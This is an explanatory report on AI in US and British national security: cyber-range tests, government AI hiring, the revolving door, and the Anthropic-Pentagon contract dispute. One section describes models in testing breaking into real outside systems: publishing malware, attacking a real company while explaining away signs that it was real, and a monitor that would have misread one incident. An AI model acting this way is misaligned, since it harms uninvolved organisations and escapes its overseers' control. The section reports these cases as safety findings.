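The run counts in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* exclude one GPT-6 Astra run that an unrelated fault cut short. Besides applying known methods, the models formed and tested theories about the defences and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

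The test was still easier than a real attack. No human team was watching the network, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and one of Windows' main protections was off for technical reasons. A set-up error also let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they had no login details. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI nevertheless called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because a larger budget or a human guide could improve it.

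Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautioned that the result didn't prove AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could get into some British company networks without human help. He expected open models to reach the same level during 2027.

A price of $168 for a successful attack is very low, but AISI didn't measure the cost of stopping one, so the figure doesn't show whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. A company could also pay about the same to have a model look for weaknesses in its own network. Governments have a more immediate problem keeping their information current. Zero Energy took five months to build, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. Haigh advised organisations to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

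### When models attacked real systems by mistake

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during testing, several of its models had got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic then searched more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that its models had also broken into outside organisations.

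Anthropic examined four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September. All came from exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a set-up error had connected them. Mythos 5, a later version of the model, published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, which shared the fictional target's name, but attacked it anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise. An unreleased research model stopped when it realised its surroundings were real, but usually carried on when Anthropic reran parts of that test.

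Anthropic at first described these cases as closer to operational failures, but later concluded that the models had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The models did not try to hide what they did. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models behaved similarly about 30 per cent of the time.

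AISI, a government tester, had the same problem. In August it reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. This time the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. A state's offensive programme would give it that instruction, probably with the usual safeguards switched off. Novotny told Axios that if Cyber Command trained a model to hack an entire country, it would know beforehand about the hospitals and schools there and would check that the model did as intended. He also ruled out releasing a tool with no human involved. Those rules are sensible, but Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed how badly its models could behave.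 One of its monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the system to wrongly classify the situation as one where nothing real was at stake.

Clear orders would reduce the danger. None of the instructions in Anthropic's four cases listed the systems the model was allowed to attack, and Opus 4.7 went ahead far less often when researchers added signs that nobody had authorised it. A military operation would normally have a defined target. If its model strayed anyway, into a hospital or a neutral country's network, the victim would see an attack by a foreign state and might not believe it was an accident. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript so that outsiders could examine it. An intelligence agency would be very reluctant to publish one, even if it could calm a crisis.

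## How AI experts enter government service, and why many leave

Armed forces and intelligence agencies need people who understand how frontier models behave to test the models, defend against them or keep them on target in an attack. Most of those people work for companies. Tech Force, the largest American scheme for recruiting technologists, had about 500 people at work in November 2026. By mid-2026, the US government had lost a net total of about 16,700 technology staff since President Trump took office.

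### Direct hiring with special pay

Direct-hire authority lets a US agency that is short of candidates appoint a qualified applicant to a permanent or temporary job without first ranking everyone who applied. Other rules let agencies pay more than the standard scale for scarce skills. In NSPM-11, the White House told agencies to use such powers to hire technical AI staff faster, but it set no hiring target or deadline.

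The Biden administration had tried much the same thing after an executive order on AI in October 2023. By April 2024 agencies had hired more than 150 people into AI and "AI-enabling" posts, according to *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government*, a progress report on the administration's "AI Talent Surge". Applications for such posts had doubled compared with the same months of the two previous years.

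The best-known team from that period was the AI Corps at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which had 50 posts. More than 3,000 people had applied by April 2024, and the department announced its first ten recruits that June (Axios, *DHS hires first 10 AI Corps members*, 2024). Some came from big technology companies and start-ups, others from elsewhere in government. Applications eventually passed 14,000, or 280 for each post. The team built a generative AI tool for the whole department and helped its agencies with their own projects.

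The DHS AI Corps has since reportedly disbanded, with its remaining members moved to other work. DHS did not answer FedScoop's questions for *Secret Service begins recruiting for AI working group*, so the reason isn't public, but a shortage of applicants almost certainly wasn't the cause. The department lost more than 800 IT managers in 14 months. Chris Kraft, who led the AI Corps, is now chief information officer of the Secret Service, where he is recruiting a ten-person AI group on the same model. He thinks a team inside one agency will be closer to the work than a central team that visits from outside.

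In many organisations, engineers have to become managers to be promoted. The US Air Force plans a second career track on which AI specialists can advance without managing anyone, along with faster hiring and financial incentives, according to Airforce Technology. One stated aim is to reduce the number of specialists who leave for private companies.

### Two-year tours

A shorter commitment may appeal to people who don't want a government career. The US Digital Service pioneered this approach in 2014, after the launch of the government's health insurance website failed. It hired technologists, mostly from companies, for two-year terms that they could usually renew once. The Trump administration has renamed it the US DOGE Service but kept the two-year terms. Amy Gleason, its acting head, says that after four years in government people no longer bring a private-sector perspective.

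Tech Force is a hiring initiative for agencies across the US government. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, launched it in December 2025 for people early in their careers with skills in AI, software engineering or data science. Most recruits enter at the upper-middle grades GS-13 and GS-14 and earn about $130,000 to $195,000 a year. OPM aimed to recruit 1,000 people by the end of March 2026, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025).

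OPM does the first screening itself and sends agencies shared lists of approved candidates, which saves each agency from advertising the same job. By April it had sent out three lists with just over 700 names, FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies* reported. Turning names into staff took much longer:

| Date in 2026 | Hired | At work |
|---|---|---|
| May | about 200 | about 10 |
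| Mid-June | about 250 | about 100 |
| 17 November | not given | about 500 |

Scott Kupor, OPM's director, gave the November figure at a conference and said the programme was "going really well", according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). OPM still expects to reach 1,000. Between June and November the number of recruits at work grew by about 80 a month. At that pace Tech Force would reach its goal in late May 2027, about 14 months late. The first recruits would be due to leave a year after that unless their agencies extended their terms.

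The programme is small compared with the government's loss of IT staff. Federal News Network's *Trump administration builds on Tech Force model to recruit IT workers* reports that nearly 20,000 federal IT workers had left under the Trump administration by June 2026, and that new hires replaced only a small part of them. The full 1,000 would make up about 6 per cent of the net loss, and the 500 at work in November about 3 per cent. The comparison is crude, since many of those who left ran networks or help desks rather than working on AI, but they knew the old systems that the new engineers have been hired to modernise.

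The administration caused many of the departures. It offered staff incentives to resign, dismissed probationary employees, and closed 18F, a team of technologists that built software for other agencies. FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners* noted that former federal technologists have pointed out the irony of a recruitment drive so soon afterwards.

### War Force

On 30 June 2026, OPM and the Pentagon launched War Force, a military branch of Tech Force. It recruits "forward deployed engineers", who work alongside military units and adapt software, including frontier AI, to the units' needs. Applicants must be US citizens who can obtain a Secret or Top Secret clearance. They need relevant experience, usually a year at the level just below the post, but don't need a degree.

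The job is at grade GS-14 and pays between $125,776 and $197,200 depending on location, according to *Pentagon Campaign Seeks Engineers for Defense AI and Software Modernization*. The posting on USAJOBS, the government's recruitment site, offers a two-year term that the employer can extend to four. Those hired have no right to another federal job when the term ends.

OPM's *War Force to Recruit Top Engineers to Enhance American Military Technological Dominance* announces a campaign to attract "hundreds of highly qualified applicants", a smaller goal than the plan to hire hundreds of engineers described in news reports. Kupor's count in November covered Tech Force as a whole and gave no separate number for War Force, so War Force's results are unknown.

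Even several hundred hires would replace few of the workers the Pentagon lost. Its civilian workforce fell nearly 11 per cent, from 778,188 in December 2024 to 695,248 in January 2026. About 7,600 of those who left worked in IT, according to Defense News' *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ campaign in push for software engineers*, which draws on figures from Congress's auditors. War Force would need about 760 recruits to replace a tenth of them.

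Short terms also create a maintenance problem. If an engineer builds a tool for a unit and leaves after two years, someone else has to keep it working, and there are now fewer permanent IT staff who might do that.

### Company staff on leave, and officers in the reserve

Tech Force also borrows managers from companies. The managers take unpaid leave, work for the government for a limited period and then return to their employers. By June 2026 Tech Force had 37 partner companies, which nominate staff for these posts, provide training and help Tech Force recruits find private-sector jobs when their terms end. The first borrowed manager was due to start at OPM that month, and the agency had not disclosed the manager's employer.

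Tech Force's industry partners include OpenAI, Google, xAI, Palantir and Anduril, all of which sell or want to sell AI to the armed forces. MeriTalk's *OPM Expands Tech Force With 9 New Industry Partners* does not list Anthropic among them. Anthropic's engineers were helping the NSA with Mythos that same month, but as employees of a supplier.

The US Army lets some executives serve without leaving their companies. In June 2025 it created Detachment 201, an Army Reserve unit for senior technologists, and commissioned four men as lieutenant colonels: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI. Career officers usually need more than 15 years to reach that rank. The four were to advise the Army part-time, for about 120 hours a year. Reserve pay is very small compared with what such people earn in industry, so it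 neither attracts nor deters them.

The four officers serve three weeks a year, which is enough time to tell generals which technologies to buy but far too little to build or test anything. The scheme gives the Army advice from people it could never afford to employ, but it does nothing to ease the shortage of working engineers. There is little public evidence of what the officers have achieved.

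### The reserve that NSPM-11 ordered

In NSPM-11 Trump called for an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve", a pool of experts outside government who would help with AI problems when needed. He gave OPM 120 days, until 3 October 2026. By early December no one had publicly announced that the reserve was open, and it was probably not yet operating.

OPM may have complied with the order even if the reserve did not exist by the deadline, because it only had to "initiate efforts to establish" the reserve by then. A few planning meetings would satisfy that wording. The White House's public summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), was more definite and described the memorandum as "establishing" the reserve. The law firm Crowell & Moring more cautiously called it a proposal in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*.

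If a new model turned out to be able to break into power stations, officials might need twenty people who could work out how to limit the damage. Recruiting and clearing them in the usual way could take months. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* found that the existing ways of bringing in outside experts are too slow and too small for such a crisis. It recommended a reserve whose members already hold clearances, and "zero-hour" contracts, which the government signs in advance and activates only when it needs the person. Mahmood (2026), in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, proposed a part-time reserve attached to Tech Force.

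Trump's memorandum leaves the difficult details to OPM, including how many members there would be, what they would be paid, how long they would serve, whether they would get clearances beforehand and whether their employers would have to release them. Employers' consent could be the weakest point, because in an emergency caused by a frontier model, the company that built the model would badly need the people who understand it best.

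### Why willing people don't arrive

Many technologists are interested in government work. The Tech Talent Project, which helps governments recruit them, has heard from about 11,000. NobleReach, a non-profit that places young technologists in public service, had 250 applicants for the 20 places in its first group and 3,000 for a later one. MeriTalk reported these figures from a conference in November 2026. Jennifer Anastasoff, who runs the Tech Talent Project, disputed the idea that pay alone keeps experienced people away. She judged an agency by whether it could hire an interested candidate within two months.

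Most agencies probably hire too slowly, and good candidates take other jobs while they wait. In May, five months after Tech Force opened, about 190 of its 200 hires had yet to start. Dawn Zimmer, chief information officer at the Department of Energy, complained in June that it took too long to bring people in even after Tech Force had found them.

Applicants to War Force go through many steps. They must pass an online assessment of about two hours and a 90-minute coding test. Reviewers then check their résumés, OPM interviews them, and the hiring agency interviews them again before it begins reference and security checks. The assessment and coding test at least measure skill, which older federal procedures often failed to do.

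The law also gives veterans preference. Among War Force candidates, OPM places qualified veterans ahead of everyone else and doesn't rank by score, so a veteran who barely passes the coding test comes before a non-veteran who excels at it. Pete Waterman, who directs the government's programme for approving cloud services, wrote in an August post that the preference had made Tech Force hiring difficult. His agency temporarily put him on leave because of the post. The rule is meant to help people who have served find work, and it wasn't designed for choosing specialists in a scarce skill.

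Security clearance adds more delay because investigators look into a candidate's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct before the candidate can see secret material. Kaydee James, chief of staff of the Pentagon's AI office, named clearances and the hiring process as the office's main difficulties. The citizenship rule also excludes many of the field's best researchers, including some of the engineers who built Anthropic's newest models.

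The pay gap depends on the job. AI companies pay between $200,000 and about $500,000 for most counter-intelligence posts, according to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*, so the bottom of that range is just above War Force's top salary. No government could match the offers made to the most sought-after AI researchers. Mint's *Anthropic’s standoff with the Pentagon shakes up AI talent race* reported that some have been worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and $200 million is about a thousand years of War Force's top salary. But very few people get such offers, and an engineer two or three years out of university might well accept $150,000 to work on an interesting problem.

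For AI experts considering a government job, shares can matter more than salary. US law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, so a new recruit may have to sell shares in a former employer. Employees of private start-ups often can't sell their shares when they want to, and those who expect the price to rise may not want to sell. Mahmood lists these divestment rules, along with pay caps and slow hiring, among the things that make government an uncompetitive employer.

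Researchers also need computing power. At a frontier company they can run experiments on very large clusters of chips, whereas secret government work has to run on separate, approved machines. NSPM-11 required that a plan be produced within 90 days to give every national security agency "adequate access" to advanced computing, which suggests that some lacked it. The Pentagon's own computing plan is still unfunded. A researcher who joins before the machines arrive may find little work that they couldn't do at a larger scale in a company.

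Some experts object to particular military uses of AI. Caitlin Kalinowski, who oversaw hardware in OpenAI's robotics division, resigned after the company agreed in early 2026 to supply models for classified Pentagon networks. She accepted that AI had an important role in national security, but thought that surveillance of Americans without a judge's approval and killing without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". Max Schwarzer, a vice president of research at OpenAI, left for Anthropic, which had refused to drop its limits on those uses. He mentioned Anthropic's values and wanting to return to hands-on research, so the Pentagon deal may have been only part of his reason.

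In March, more than 30 employees of Google and OpenAI, including Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, signed a court brief supporting Anthropic's case against the government (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). They are a tiny share of the two companies' staff, but they may still have influence, because junior researchers notice what the leading scientists in their field will and won't support. Neither the brief nor the resignations amount to a boycott of defence work. A government that put firm limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons might recruit some of the people who now stay away.

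Even a well-qualified expert who is willing to serve can be turned away. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. While he was going through the entry process, officials gave the job to Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's science office (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction. The government was in a legal dispute with Anthropic at the time, but it isn't known whether this affected the decision.

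Reviews have concluded that the Pentagon also can't reliably identify which of its people have AI skills or which posts require them, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI*. A military engineer with AI skills may therefore spend years in a post that doesn't use them, which is a good reason to leave.

### Britain and China

Britain has attracted frontier researchers to one small organisation, AISI, which began in 2023 as a government task force and had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI. In 2025 it advertised technical posts at £65,000 to £145,000, with a special allowance on top of normal civil service pay. The top salary is close to the highest that War Force offers.

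Pay therefore can't explain AISI's success. It gives researchers early access to the newest models and publishes much of their work, which matters to people who may want to return to research elsewhere. All its technical staff work on the same subject, while Tech Force recruits are spread across the government, working on everything from tax systems to drones. AISI has about a fifth as many people as Tech Force, but probably more who could analyse a frontier model in depth. Armed forces can follow its example only in part, because most researchers find testing a model for dangers much easier to reconcile with their principles than using one to choose targets.

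China relies less on recruiting people in mid-career than on universities that train students for defence work from the start. In 2019 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute estimated that more than 10,000 graduates of the universities known as the Seven Sons of National Defence entered the defence research sector each year, close to 30 per cent of those who found jobs. The figure covers every kind of engineering, from shipbuilding to rocketry. There is no reliable public count of AI specialists in the PLA or its suppliers.

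If one in twenty of those graduates worked on AI, a share chosen only for illustration, China would add 500 people a year to military AI, as many as Tech Force has placed in the whole US government. But the graduates would be beginners, and most would join state-owned arms companies and institutes. The American equivalents of these employers are private contractors, which Tech Force figures leave out. China's pipeline is still larger and steadier than the American schemes, but its best AI researchers, like America's, tend to work for commercial companies. The PLA has requested DeepSeek's models by name, which suggests that it can't produce everything it needs with its own people.

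### From government to the companies

AI companies have also been hiring former officials. On 2 or 3 November 2026, OpenAI announced that Dan Driscoll, US Army secretary until September, would become its senior counsellor for national security modernisation. He will advise the company's leaders and explain to its staff what security organisations need, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI taps former US army secretary Dan Driscoll for national security role* (2026). Driscoll had left the Pentagon after months of tension with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, partly over the dismissal of senior officers, so OpenAI did not recruit him out of office.

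Driscoll is the most senior recent example, but OpenAI began earlier. In June 2024 it appointed Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA, to its board and its safety and security committee. In June 2026 it hired Dean Ball, who had helped shape the Trump administration's first AI policies, to lead a team on frontier AI policy and the company's internal governance (Axios, *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026). Members of Anthropic's national security advisory council, set up in August 2025, have a looser tie to the company than full-time employees do. They include David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, who ran cybersecurity at the NSA.

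Companies want former intelligence officers mainly for protection. A spy could copy a frontier model, or bribe or blackmail the people who know how to make the next one. In an advertisement for a security engineer, Anthropic described itself as "one of the most interesting targets in the world" for hostile states and advanced criminals. Former counter-intelligence officers can recognise an approach by a foreign intelligence service. Revelio Labs, which tracks hiring, considers this kind of recruitment new at frontier AI companies. Recruiters say that demand exceeds the number of people with the right experience, so companies and governments are competing for them.

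Part of this movement serves the government's own aims. In NSPM-11, Trump told the intelligence agencies to help companies protect their most advanced models from theft. A former NSA officer who does that work at Anthropic or OpenAI still makes it harder for China to obtain American models, and the company pays the salary. But the NSA loses someone who took years to train.

The White House has lost AI staff too. David Sacks left his post as Trump's AI adviser in early 2026 to join a presidential advisory council. In June his colleague Sriram Krishnan was due to leave within weeks, and Thomas Lind, head of policy for the national cyber director, also planned to go, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). The administration issued its two main AI security directives that month, so some of the people who knew the subject best were leaving just as agencies began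 carrying them out.

### The conflict of interest

An official who hopes to work for an AI company has a reason to please it while still in office. Without doing anything improper, the official may be a little slower to question a contract or quicker to accept the company's account of its own safety tests. If the company hires the official, it gains someone who knows which officials matter and what they worry about. The managers on loan to Tech Force have an even more direct interest, since they expect to return to their employers.

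Driscoll's career shows why outsiders find it hard to judge whether an official has favoured a future employer. He was secretary of the Army when it commissioned Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and OpenAI hired Driscoll 17 months later. He had also pressed troops to adopt new technology and overseen private partnerships worth billions of dollars, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Turns to Ex-Army Secretary for Cybersecurity Counsel* (2026). No public evidence suggests that he favoured OpenAI, and a secretary who believed in the technology would have done the same things.

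Both parties have such cases. The Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in government, has identified more than 100 former senior Biden officials who joined the AI industry, 22 of them at OpenAI. The group wants a future Democratic administration to keep them out of high office, especially jobs in AI policy or procurement. The count shows how common the move is, but not how many of these officials did anything for their future employers while in government.

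People who enter government can also bring interests with them. Jason Matheny, the founding director of CSET, worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022. He brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets universities and some non-profits lend staff to the government. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), both men had ties to a non-profit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, and Matheny's recruits later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. Some critics call this a conflict of interest.

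The case for a conflict of interest is weaker than it sounds, because Anthropic was founded only in 2021 and sold nothing to the public when Matheny made the appointment. People who worry about AI risks would also have favoured those policies regardless of who had invested in the company. Buchanan's later move from the White House to advising Anthropic raises the more common problem of officials leaving to work for companies in the field they handled in government.

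The reply to all these concerns is that governments need such people. Only a few thousand people in the world have worked closely on frontier models, and nearly all of them learned the work at a company. A state that refused to hire them would have to accept the companies' descriptions of what their models can do. AISI might not have been able to test Mythos or GPT-6 Astra properly without researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A strict ban on moving to industry afterwards would also discourage applicants, since Tech Force promises young engineers that two years in government will be good for their careers.

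The need for expertise is a good reason to hire people from companies, but it doesn't justify letting them decide matters that affect their employers. An engineer on leave from Palantir can improve a payroll system without helping to choose the Pentagon's next targeting software. The need for expertise is also a weaker defence of former officials like Driscoll, who are valuable to companies because they know the government. US rules limit how soon former senior officials may lobby their old departments, but don't stop them from joining a supplier. Publishing the names and employers of borrowed managers would be an easy improvement, but as of June OPM had not done so even for the first one.

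### National security or modernisation

Most of the hiring so far has been for general modernisation. In December 2025 Kupor said on television that Tech Force was an effort to modernise agencies and rely less on contractors, according to Fox Business' *Inside the Trump administration's AI 'Tech Force' designed to modernize the government*. He named the Department of War, the Treasury and the health department among the employers. In April the Treasury's chief information officer said he had "already recruited over 100 people" from Tech Force. If those were firm hires, the Treasury accounted for about half of the 200 that OPM reported a month later.

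Security became more prominent in the following months. OPM added cybersecurity posts in April because agencies asked for them, and Trump's June executive order gave OPM 60 days to expand that part of the programme. NSPM-11 and War Force came within the same month. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, tied War Force to "American military technological dominance" and to the strategy that treats military AI as a race. These steps followed the alarm over Mythos, though the Pentagon was already planning to recruit more AI staff.

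Even then, OPM did not treat security as the main purpose. In its 30 July guidance, reported in MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Prioritize Tech Talent in FY 2027 Hiring Plans*, it asked agencies for plans to recruit in AI and cybersecurity but also in digital services for the public. It mentioned War Force as an option "where applicable". Its most measurable target, that a third of outside hires should be early in their careers, has more to do with an ageing workforce than with China.

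The staff cuts are the strongest evidence that fear of a rival does not drive American hiring. The Pentagon shed about 7,600 IT workers while its leaders were warning that the United States could lose an AI race. Hegseth had argued in March 2025 that automation would let the department manage with fewer civilians and put more resources where they were needed most. He may have thought that the people who left were not the ones the Pentagon needed for such a race. But the Pentagon did not wait for replacements, and more than a year passed before it opened War Force to applicants.

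## How governments obtain AI from private companies

A government that can't recruit enough AI experts can still try to get the models those experts build. It can buy access, install a model on its classified networks, write conditions into the contract, take a stake in the company, compel the company to cooperate under emergency law or start a project of its own. The United States has tried most of these since 2025. It has threatened to use emergency law but has not used it, and a state-run project to build the most advanced AI is still a proposal.

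### Why states depend on companies

Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025, according to Stanford University's 2026 *AI Index*. The previous edition gave a total of $109.1 billion for 2024. By comparison, the Pentagon's unfunded AI computing plan would cost $46 billion. The private investment total covers everything from medical software to chatbots, so only part of it pays for frontier models. But it excludes what companies such as Google and Microsoft spend on data centres from their own revenue, so it understates what industry can spend.

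Chinese companies attract much less private money, about $9.3 billion in 2024 according to the same index, and state funds make up some of the difference.

In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to CBS News' *What's behind the Anthropic-Pentagon feud*. Together these contracts come to less than 0.3 per cent of that year's private investment in AI. A leading AI company can afford to lose such a contract, but the bigger danger is losing other customers, many of which also sell to the Pentagon and can't risk offending it.

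### Purchase and classified deployment

A government that simply buys a model usually gets the commercial version, on the seller's terms. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the standard version of Claude, Anthropic's main model, refused some prompts. Anthropic had to adapt the model to the agency's work.

Government staff may also get less out of a model than private customers. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quoted an official who pays for Claude at home and can do in 20 minutes with it what takes four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, did not let the official build AI agents or connect a model to an email inbox.

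Classified work requires much more preparation. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret clearance. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through partners' platforms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic hands over a finished model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before anyone uses it. From then on Anthropic can't see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. To provide an update, it has to train a replacement model.

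The contract is the only way a supplier in this position can limit what the government does. But the government needs the supplier again for the next version, which in the case of frontier models is within months.

### The dispute over two limits

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon demanded access to the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic already allowed it to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic's restrictions had originally filled 25 pages, according to Hindustan Times, and the company gave up nearly all of them. It kept only two, a ban on mass surveillance of Americans and a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

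Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, says Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a meeting on 4 December that it could call them in real time to ask for an exception. Michael and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then spent three months exchanging draft contract terms.

On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to media reports, Anthropic raised concerns with Palantir about the role its own technology had played in the operation. Michael took this as a sign that Anthropic might one day disable its software, although Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to this use. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

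Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers national security, which can bar it from defence work. He also said he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. On 25 February the Pentagon asked contractors including Boeing and Lockheed Martin how much they relied on Anthropic, according to CNA's *How the Anthropic-Pentagon dispute over AI safeguards escalated*.

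Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, but the two sides kept talking until the deadline. The Decoder, drawing on The New York Times and The Atlantic, reported that they could not agree on whether the Pentagon could use Claude to analyse bulk commercial data about Americans, such as location records and browsing histories. US agencies can often buy such data without a warrant, so a promise to stay within the law would not have given Anthropic the protection it wanted.

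On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The Pentagon gave itself six months to phase Claude out. It could hardly have stopped sooner, because US forces were using Claude inside Maven to prepare the attack on Iran that began the next day, according to Mint's *US defence contractors are removing Anthropic's AI*.

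OpenAI announced an agreement for the Pentagon's classified networks on the same day. It said the agreement ruled out using its AI for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the prohibitions as similar to those Anthropic had sought. OpenAI also opposed the designation of Anthropic. Newsmax's *Anthropic CEO Apologizes as Pentagon Acts* (2026) reported that Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff and later apologised for its tone.

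It isn't clear why the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI what it had refused Anthropic. OpenAI's limits may mostly repeat existing law and Pentagon policy, in which case they would restrict little if the policy changed. The administration also had a better relationship with OpenAI. On 1 May the Pentagon announced deals for classified work with several of the largest technology companies and said they had all agreed to "any lawful use", according to The New York Times' *Pentagon Makes Deals With A.I. Companies to Expand Classified Work* (2026).

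Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". The letter informing Anthropic of its designation arrived the same day. Soon afterwards Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, ordered military commanders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, including from nuclear weapons and missile defence systems. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reported that only Davies could grant exemptions, and only for critical work with no workable alternative. Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March.

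### What each side argued

Anthropic's case on weapons was technical. Amodei told Michael that Claude wasn't reliable enough to fight without human control, given the consequences of a mistake. A person familiar with the company's position told CBS News that a mistake could, for example, cause a failed mission or an unintended escalation. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that legislators had written the existing law before AI could combine scattered records about millions of people. The company also had a moral objection, and Amodei said openly that in a few cases AI could undermine democratic values instead of defending them. He accepted that military decisions belonged to the Pentagon, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

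The Pentagon argued that the law already forbade the uses Anthropic feared and that obeying the law was the user's responsibility. In its statement on the designation, reported in KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), it said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". Michael worried that troops would come to rely on a model and then be barred from using it in an emergency. Officials gave the example of a nuclear-capable missile flying towards the United States. Intercepting a missile kills nobody, so a ban on lethal autonomous warfare might not have applied, but no commander would want to settle that question during an attack. Anthropic's offer to grant exceptions by telephone made Michael's worry more plausible.

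Some people outside the administration also supported the Pentagon on the principle. Frank Kendall, a former secretary of the Air Force, wrote in The New York Times that the government must be free to use what it buys in any lawful way. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that a company can refuse to sell to the armed forces, but that selling to them while keeping control over lawful uses creates too much uncertainty.

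These are good reasons for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, and Anthropic never disputed its right to do so, but they are much weaker reasons for the designation. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat on the armed services and intelligence committees, called the designation a misuse of a tool meant for technology that adversaries control. Neil Chilson, a Republican former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, thought the military would find it harder to get the best technology as a result.

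### The removal order and its reversal

The deadline for removing Claude moved from 27 August, the end of Hegseth's six months, to 2 September under Davies's first order. On 2 April she issued a nearly identical order that moved it to 29 September and no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply-chain risk. The Air Force did not write its own order, which was less than a page long, until 21 May.

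On 9 July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to report any use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). In mid-July the Air Force sent a similar letter to many of the largest military contractors. The letter covered the software in their weapons and control systems, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that companies that did not comply could lose all their Pentagon business. Making an inventory was hard because software firms build on one another's products, and a contractor may not know that a program it uses sends some of its work to Claude.

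About a month later, the Air Force reversed itself and told the same contractors that they did not have to remove Anthropic's products from its systems immediately, and that this guidance might change again depending on the lawsuits. Any contractor that had promptly obeyed the first letter had spent money on a change the Air Force no longer required.

The Pentagon continued to switch suppliers. Michael said on 10 September that about 90 per cent of its classified work had moved and that Maven had moved months earlier. He said Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either. He had a strong interest in saying this, but the speed of the change is good evidence that Claude was replaceable for most of this work. Vincent reported that Michael thought the Pentagon had been wrong to depend on a single model, whatever happened with Anthropic.

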